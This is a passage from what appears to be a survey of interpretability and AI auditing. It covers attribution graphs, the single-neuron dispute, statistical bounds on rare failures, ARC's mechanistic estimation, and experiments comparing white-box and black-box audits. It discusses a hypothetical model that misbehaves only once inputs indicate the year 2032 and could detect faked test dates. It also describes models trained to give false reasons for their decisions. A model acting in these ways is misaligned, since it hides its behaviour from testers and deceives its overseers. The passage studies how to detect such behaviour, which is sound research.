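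In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's announcement of the two papers said that understanding a graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words. At that rate, ten thousand prompts would take at least 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, and most of the graphs would not give satisfying insight.

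Two gaps account for some of the failures. The graphs don't explain where error terms come from, so a path traced back to an error term ends there. The original graphs also can't explain the attention weights, a limitation they share with the relevance rules that hold attention constant. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

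### Automating the labelling and tracing

Language models can take over some of the human work of describing a network's parts. In 2024, researchers used them to describe all 458,752 MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B, at about 4.6 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total. At the same price, labelling the working features in the largest Sonnet dictionary, which covers one layer of one model, would cost about $540,000.

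Tracing is harder to automate than labelling. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a package that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models but requires transcoders already trained for each model. A person still has to interpret the graph. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to automate that step, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters.

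*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses gradients to trace a model's outputs directly through its neurons, the individual units of its MLPs. It finds that a computation can be described about as compactly with neurons as with the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task. Using neurons removes the need to train a dictionary, provided that people can understand what the neurons do.

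### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. They then took simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, and removed every part of the network that each task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

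Making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Making the model larger improved this trade-off. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Like Rudin's readable models, they help only people who can still choose which model to train, though Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing ordinary ones.

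### Why some researchers stopped trying to explain everything

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the main groups in the field and the producer of Gemma Scope 2, had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Progress had been slower than the team hoped, and it found it hard to tell whether a better dictionary brought it closer to understanding a model. The team now prefers to start with a specific safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure whether they solve it.

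This approach gives only partial explanations. A hospital that wants to know whether its model uses a patient's postcode doesn't need an account of the model's other concepts. But someone looking for unexpected faults can't specify in advance which concept to check, so a full account would be much more useful to them. Researchers have also directly tested how much these tools help auditors in practice.

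### The dispute over single neurons

Nearly all the dictionary research assumes that individual neurons are too tangled to interpret. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped produce some of the early evidence for this assumption, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it is wrong.

That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally understandable. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated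 concepts.

Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks many neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings because training extends their original meaning. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

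Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgement. It changes with how weak an activation can be and still count, and with what an observer considers "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an observer might count all of these as one topic or as three.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's,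 because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions written by AI agents can predict what neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Given only a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, since most random text is unrelated to the neuron's topic. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have several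 unrelated roles.

They also set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) objects in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this result came from a single model and left out a block of neurons that is always active. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, though 12% would have been enough if the rule for choosing which to keep had ranked all the neurons together.

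inneratom-ai then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew so much faster that the number needed still rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
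| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person who spent one second on each neuron would need about 79 hours to go through the 286,000 counted for a single token. A large model would therefore be hard to read even if every neuron had one clear function. But those neurons include nearly everything that affects the model's predictions, and many questions can be answered with far fewer. Arora and colleagues found a grammar circuit of about 100 neurons, which a person could study in an afternoon.

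Interpretable neurons would remove the need to train a dictionary, which takes a lot of computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without training a dictionary or labelling any examples. The neurons generally detected it better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

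The results of the neuron studies may also depend on the texts researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would still predict a neuron's behaviour on nonsense, on patterns that appear only in the prompt, or on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Researchers describe a neuron based on the inputs they have seen activate it. If an unusual prompt activates the neuron for another reason, people who trust the description could misinterpret the model when they most need to understand it.

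## What testing can show when most inputs are never tried

Every black-box explanation depends on which inputs were tried, just as researchers' descriptions of neurons depend on the texts they ran. The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so a person can test them all. With 30 yes/no features, there would be 2³⁰ possible applicants, or about 1.07 billion, which a fast computer could still test. The 398 yes/no features in the New York hospital study allow 2³⁹⁸ different records, or about 10¹²⁰, but the team had 4,784 test patients.

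Nearly all of those records are absurd, since a typical one lists about 199 medications for an emergency patient. But there are still too many realistic records to try. There are about 81 billion ways to choose five medications out of 398, and running a model on every combination would take two and a half years at a thousand runs per second. Six medications would take almost 170 years.

### What a random sample supports

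Testing can measure an average even when most inputs are never tried, because the precision depends on the number of tests rather than the number of untried inputs. If a model is wrong for a share p of patients, the error rate measured on n randomly chosen patients typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 4,784 patients, that is at most 0.7 percentage points, whether there are a billion possible records or 10¹²⁰.

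Rare failures are harder. Suppose an engineer looks for one serious fault and finds it in none of n randomly chosen patients. If the fault affects a share p of all patients, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This means that if the true rate were higher, all n tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

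For 4,784 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,600, so a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year could still have about 63 failures a year. To support a target of one failure in a billion, the engineer would need three billion tests without a failure. A computer could run them in 35 days at a thousand per second, but no hospital has records of three billion patients. If one test failed, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the same target would require 4.7 billion tests.

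### When real inputs differ from the tested ones

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose the fault occurs only with one combination of medications, which 1 in 10,000 of the hospital's patients receive. There is a 62% chance that none of the 4,784 test patients received it, and in that case the engineer's bound of 1 in 1,600 is correct. But if a second hospital gives the combination to 1 in 50 patients, the model's failure rate there is 32 times the bound.

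Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to worry about failures too rare to appear in tests. First, people may run a finished system on far more inputs than its developers tried, so even a one-in-a-billion failure may eventually happen. Second, the inputs may change, sometimes because someone is trying to make the system fail. A person who knows an input that causes a failure can enter it every time, however rare it was among the test cases.

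### Test inputs that could not be real

Analysts can go beyond recorded cases by altering them or inventing new ones. Krause and colleagues consider invented inputs a particularly promising way to probe a model. But partial dependence overwrites one feature in every row and keeps the others unchanged, so some of the resulting rows can describe people who could not exist.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are 20 years old and have never worked, while the other half are 60 and have worked for 40 years. The model declines an application only if the years in work exceed the applicant's age minus 15, which must be a mistake, so it approves all of these applicants. To find the partial dependence at age 20, an analyst sets the age to 20 in every row. Half the rows now describe a 20-year-old with 40 years of experience, and the model declines them, so the average output is 1/2. When the analyst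 sets the age to 60 instead, every row is possible and the average is 1. The model approves every real applicant of either age, but the curve makes it seem to favour older ones.

KernelSHAP has the same problem because it fills in unknown features from other people's records. For a 60-year-old applicant with 40 years in work, it would give +1/4 to age and −1/4 to years in work.

These numbers accurately describe the model, which would decline the impossible applicants. An auditor searching for hidden rules might be glad to discover the check for mistakes. The numbers are misleading only if someone takes them as evidence of how the lender treats real people.

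Using only realistic inputs would avoid this, but it can hide which of two linked inputs a model uses. Among these applicants, age and years in work always change together. If another model approved only the 60-year-olds, no realistic test could show whether it was using their age or their experience. An analyst would have to try an impossible applicant to find out. Prospector, the tool with sliders for a patient's values, greys out only values known to be impossible.

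A model can also behave differently on an explainer's artificial inputs than on real ones, so the explanation may describe behaviour that users never encounter. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a language model that behaves well until its input shows that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on current news articles, but other details, such as the name of the president, might not fit the new date, and a capable model could detect the mismatch.

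### How many queries it takes to find a sufficient reason

*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many queries a tester needs to find a sufficient reason for a model's output. It considers models with n yes/no features in which every input has a sufficient reason of at most k features. A tester who knows nothing else about the model needs at least on the order of 2ᵏ queries in the worst case, and about 2ᵏ × k × log n are enough.

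A model with 10,000 binary features might approve everyone except people with one particular combination of values on 20 of them. An auditor wants a sufficient reason for one person's approval. The person's value on any one of those 20 features is a sufficient reason if it differs from the rejected combination, but the auditor doesn't know which features those are. Every query returns "approve" until one includes the whole combination. If all combinations are equally likely to be the rejected one, the chance of finding it within q queries is at most q/2²⁰.

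| Features in the combination | Possible combinations of values | Time for that many queries at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

With the record of just one refused person, the auditor could easily find the combination by changing one feature at a time. After 10,000 queries, the 20 changes that led to approval would identify the combination. A combination of 40 features would take the same number of queries.

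Access to the model's structure would help even more. The 20-feature version can be written as a decision tree with only 41 nodes, and the path to its one "decline" leaf lists the whole combination. Some explanations are hard to compute even with full access to a model, but a person could read this one in seconds.

Testers can use fewer queries if they accept a reason that usually holds. Blanc and colleagues describe a 2021 algorithm that finds such reasons for any model, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially in k and n. However, its guarantee covers only most inputs, and both "most" and "usually" assume that every combination of input values is equally likely. Blanc and colleagues call this a significant shortcoming. In the hospital's data, the guarantee would be about patients who received around 199 medications each.

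### Why monotone models need fewer tests

A model is monotone if changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never turn an approval into a refusal. A points system without negative points is monotone if each feature is worded so that "yes" is the favourable answer, as in "low debt". The loan tree is not monotone, because a high income turns approval into refusal for an applicant with high debt and a guarantor.

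In a monotone model, one query can prove that a reason is sufficient. The tester keeps the favourable values in the proposed reason and sets every other feature to "no". If the model still approves, it must approve everyone who has those favourable values, since changing any other feature to "yes" could only help them. With 10,000 features and a reason that uses 20 of them, that one query proves that the model approves 2⁹⁹⁸⁰ inputs.

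Blanc and colleagues used this property to find a sufficient reason with a number of queries proportional to at most k⁸ × log n. This bound grows slowly as features are added, but k⁸ is already 25.6 billion when k is 20. An older method that tries to drop each feature once needs only n queries, or 10,000 in this example. A few months later, *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) reduced the number to about k × log n, the best possible apart from a constant factor. For 10,000 features, this method needs at most about 300 queries when k is 20 and 600 when k is 40.

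It works by repeated binary search. Suppose an applicant has eight favourable features, numbered 1 to 8, and the model approves anyone who has both 3 and 6. The tester doesn't know this and runs the following queries, setting all the features that are not listed to "no":

| Features set to "yes" | Output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | decline | more features are needed |
| 1 to 6 | approve | 7 and 8 are unnecessary |
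| 1 to 5 | decline | keep 6 |
| 6 | decline | 6 is not enough |
| 1 to 3, and 6 | approve | 4 and 5 are unnecessary |
| 1, 2 and 6 | decline | keep 3 |
| 3 and 6 | approve | 3 and 6 are a sufficient reason |

Seven queries are enough, although the eight features allow 256 different inputs.

The method requires the tester to choose the inputs. Blanc and colleagues proved that someone who sees a monotone model's behaviour only on random inputs may again need on the order of 2ᵏ examples. This seriously limits outsiders who have to work from recorded decisions, as the journalists who studied COMPAS did.

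Finding the shortest reason for a particular applicant can also still take many tests. Gupta and Manoj describe a model that approves anyone with more than k favourable features and declines anyone with fewer. Among people with exactly k, it approves only those with one particular set. If an applicant has 30 favourable features and k is 15, any 16 of them are a sufficient reason. But there are about 155 million sets of 15, and only one is sufficient. A tester may have to try half of them to shorten the reason from 16 features to 15.

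Testers also have to know that the model is monotone. They can't confirm this with a modest number of queries, because monotonicity could fail on just one combination of 40 features. Someone who can see a points system's weights only has to check that none of the 10,000 weights is negative, instead of running a trillion tests.

### Calculating the chance of a rare failure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops methods for predicting a neural network's behaviour from its weights, applies the same idea to rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore

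10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe just by watching for it. A tester who knew the three conditions that together cause a catastrophe could estimate the probability of each separately with about a million runs, or three million in total.

Three million runs is a bare minimum, since each condition would appear only once on average. About 100 million runs per condition would estimate each probability to within roughly 10%. Direct sampling would still need far more runs, about 10²⁰, to be that precise.

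The calculation is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Three million runs of the whole model would probably reveal such a strong link, since they would include about three catastrophes on average. But a weaker link could make the chance one in a billion, still a billion times the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly include no catastrophe. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the model's structure and the way its inputs arise.

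Hilton suggests using this approach on the model that waits until 2032 to misbehave. Testers may be unable to write one convincing article from the future, but they could generate many articles with randomly chosen presidents and other details, and a tiny fraction of those articles might be convincing. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. An algorithm that found this arrangement could estimate the chance of misbehaviour even if none of the generated articles triggered it.

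### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers the working rule of never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have.

Suppose a network takes 30 yes/no values as input, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 of the 2³⁰ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2³⁰, or about one ten-millionth, because the test results change the estimate only for the inputs checked. It could rise to 1 only with an explanation of why the network always returns 1, so a mechanistic estimate is very inaccurate when the explanation is missing something important.

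ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that good enough explanations always exist. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output. The principle states that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's own list of weights, from which an algorithm can produce a mechanistic estimate with

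average squared error ≤ Var/N

in about the time that N runs would take. The average covers many randomly chosen questions about the network, since otherwise the "explanation" could simply contain the answer to one question.

Under the principle, an algorithm only has to match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 unrelated results, an algorithm can do little more than calculate as many as it has time for. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

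Alignment Research Center researchers expect these explanations to be written in a formal language and say they may be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An auditor would get a reliable number but no account of the model that a person could follow.

### Estimates for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a particular network's average output without running it. The method is more efficient than sampling for networks that have random weights and many units per layer, when their inputs follow a normal distribution.

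For a single unit, this is a standard calculation. Suppose the unit computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within 1% by sampling would typically take about 21,000 runs.

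Deeper in the network, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. The algorithm describes them with cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm tracks them up to some order K:

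1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each layer, use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. Approximate the activation function with polynomials, and use these to calculate the cumulants of its outputs.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and report the first-order cumulant of the output.

Ignoring the higher orders causes little error in a wide network. With n units per layer, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the usual function, max(0, z), on networks with 256 units per layer:

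| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise it for real hardware.

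The algorithm is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the chance that an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it remained better than sampling and three other methods until the probabilities fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

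### Importance sampling and activation-based estimates

In earlier experiments on trained language models, a more sophisticated form of sampling had worked best. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two or four layers and fed them random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or computer code. They chose output tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

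Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a fault occurs only when 20 features are all "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. The fault affects about one input in a million. If a tester makes each feature "yes" 90% of the time, about 12% of the inputs trigger the fault. Each of these gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 1/127,000. Multiplying 12% by this weight gives the true rate of about one in a million, and a few hundred runs are enough for a good estimate.

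The tester needs to know in which direction to change the features, and ordinary outputs don't reveal this until the fault appears. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find words that would make the target token more likely. Hilton calls these methods black-box but concedes that the label is somewhat arbitrary. Someone who could only send inputs and read outputs could not have used them in this form.

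Their main activation-based method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the activations from each run into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real runs into more than four billion artificial ones. QLD performed better than ordinary sampling but worse than both versions of importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton still expect importance sampling to fail on some models, because it has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But someone who knows that the model computes SHA-256 can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of any particular output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

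Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often failed on the rarest outputs in the original experiments too, producing no examples and an estimate of zero. Because their scoring formula can't handle zeros, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

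Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates with a formula that allows zeros. They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some copies produce the token. An event with a probability of one in a billion could become nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

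When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who prefers false alarms to missed dangers might therefore choose QLD even though it is less accurate overall.

These results weaken the case for importance sampling, but activation-based methods may construct activations that no text could produce, a problem similar to that of the impossible applicant. The estimates are also hard to check, because the reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of text, and a one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in that many runs. Parulekar and Liu calculate that the reference probability for such an output is typically off by about 48%.

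### From random networks to trained ones

The cumulant method works because random weights rarely produce strong patterns in the higher-order cumulants. Training can create such patterns, and an algorithm that ignores them may miss what the network has learned. ARC has tested how hard trained networks are by studying very small ones. The networks in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* learned simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list:

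| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Share of correct answers | Best estimate of accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not yet as good as sampling |

The smallest network makes mistakes only when its two numbers are almost equal. The researchers used its weights to calculate the width of this range, which took a handful of operations instead of tens of thousands of runs. The method checks each region in which the network behaves like a linear model, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what several units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Alignment Research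 Center researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most networks of this size.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve the problem by watching networks as they train. A second program would record each new pattern as it formed and pass it to the estimation algorithm. If this took as much computation as training, it would double the computation needed to produce a model. ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in this way and using it in an estimate.

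A mechanistic estimate also requires a description of the inputs. Analyzing a language model's weights cannot show how often people will ask it for help with homework, so someone has to collect and count real requests. Similarly, the hospital's engineers might learn from the model's structure that the dangerous combination of medications causes a failure, but they would need prescription records to know how many patients receive it. If prescribing habits changed, they could recalculate the failure rate from new records without waiting for the model to fail.

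## Direct comparisons of the two approaches

Researchers can test whether a mechanistic estimate beats sampling by comparing the two methods' errors and computing time. Testing whether internal information helps someone understand a model is harder. Researchers give the same model to similar people, or to copies of the same AI auditor, let only some of them see its internals, and compare how well they do.

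### An admissions model with visible or hidden weights

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, built a model that sorts applicants for a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". They recruited 202 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. About 70% of the remaining 199 said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five web pages. The control page only listed the 15 attributes that the model uses, such as test scores. The other four pages differed in two ways:

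- **White-box or black-box.** White-box pages had a bar chart of how an applicant's weighted attributes added up and where the cut-offs lay. Black-box pages gave only the attributes and the decision.
- **Interactive or static.** Interactive pages let people change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. Static pages let them browse a fixed set of applicants.

Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which change would most improve an applicant's chances.

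| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people using white-box pages answered about one more question correctly, while those using interactive pages answered about two more and took nearly five minutes longer. The effects are smaller when calculated from the group averages, at about 0.7 of an answer for white-box pages, and 1.6 answers and 4.3 minutes for interactive ones. The published figures seem to count the control group together with the static black-box group, which lowers the baseline. By either calculation, people learned more from changing the inputs than from seeing the weights, and those who could do both learned the most.

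People with white-box pages answered more questions correctly but did not feel that they understood the model better. The chart may have made them more aware of the model's complexity. None of the pages changed how much people trusted the model. Some participants objected to letting any algorithm make the final decision, which a better explanation would not resolve.

The model was linear, so one bar chart could show everything that determined a decision. Nobody can draw such a chart for a large neural network, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether white-box explanations of large models would help people.

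### When visible weights make a mistake harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also used linear models but found that visible weights could do harm. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and the page either showed or hid its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the page presented the model.

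In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than people who saw no weights, and worst overall. An eight-feature linear model is tiny, but it was apparently too complex for many people to use quickly.

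People who saw the two-feature model's weights made better guesses, but they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights. On average, both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the mistake less than people who could not.

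The likely cause is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments.

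Rudin expects a judge to notice immediately if a readable model ignores the seriousness of the current charge. These results cast some doubt on this, because people overlooked an obvious oddity even though they could see the relevant weight. But the participants were online workers who earned a few dollars for the task. A judge knows much more about criminal charges than they knew about apartments, and has more time to study a model used every day.

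### AI auditors with and without a network's weights

An AI auditor can run thousands of calculations on a model's weights, so information overload should be less of a problem. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested this with Astra, an OpenAI model, on simulated clinical networks whose contents the researchers knew. Without tools, Astra could read raw weights only in networks with around a thousand weights, and its results varied between attempts. With a calculator, it accurately described and audited networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when it could only send inputs to the network and read the outputs.

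In a follow-up with real data, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* compared the two kinds of access on two networks that predict outcomes after a stroke. Astra's surrogates reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs when it had access to the weights, and 94.7% when it could only query the networks.

The networks have only 25 inputs and Astra could query them freely, which probably explains the tiny difference. Querying a network returns the same outputs that a program could calculate from its weights. Access to the weights should matter more when queries are limited or when a fault affects very few inputs.

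The follow-up also tested whether queries could expose flaws. The researchers planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk estimate that was too low for one group of patients. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and almost always listed it first. But it also listed many other problems, and 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. The test was easier than a search for an unknown flaw because the flaws were large and the instructions specified which kinds of problem to look for.

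### Language models that follow a hidden decision tree

Comparisons are more complicated with language models because an auditor can also prompt the model for the reasons behind an answer. A white-box tool may seem to uncover a hidden rule that such a prompt would also have revealed.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled what reasons, if any, the models gave for their decisions. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to give their true reasons after the answer, a third learned to answer without reasons, and a third learned to give false reasons based on facts that their tree did not use.

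An AI auditor, GPT-5.1, received ten inputs with the audited model's answers and wrote a rule that might explain them. Some auditors also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one white-box tool for the same ten inputs. Another language model then used the rule to predict the audited model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information for the auditor | Models with true reasons | Models with no reasons | Models with false reasons |
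|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, gradients and relevance patching (a gradient-based relative of relevance propagation) added about three to five points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

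Relevance patching had a larger advantage with fewer examples, adding about ten points with three examples instead of ten for models that gave no reasons or false ones. It also helped the auditor more in identifying which facts mattered than in predicting answers. For models that gave no reasons, the auditor scored 78.4 out of 100 for naming the right facts with relevance patching, compared with 61.6 with the ten answers alone. To predict answers, an auditor who knows that a model looks at a car's price and age still has to work out the thresholds.

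For trees that used four facts, every method was right only about 57% to 61% of the time. Such a tree has 16 leaves, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, searched for trees that fitted the ten answers, and combined their predictions by vote. It used neither the model's internals nor its stated reasons, but it scored 77.1% for models without reasons and 78.5% for models with false ones. The second figure nearly matches relevance patching's 78.7%. An auditor who makes better use of the same ten answers can therefore gain nearly as much as one who looks inside the model. However, the program had an unusual advantage, because real auditors rarely know in advance what form a hidden rule takes.

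### A limit on what internal information can add

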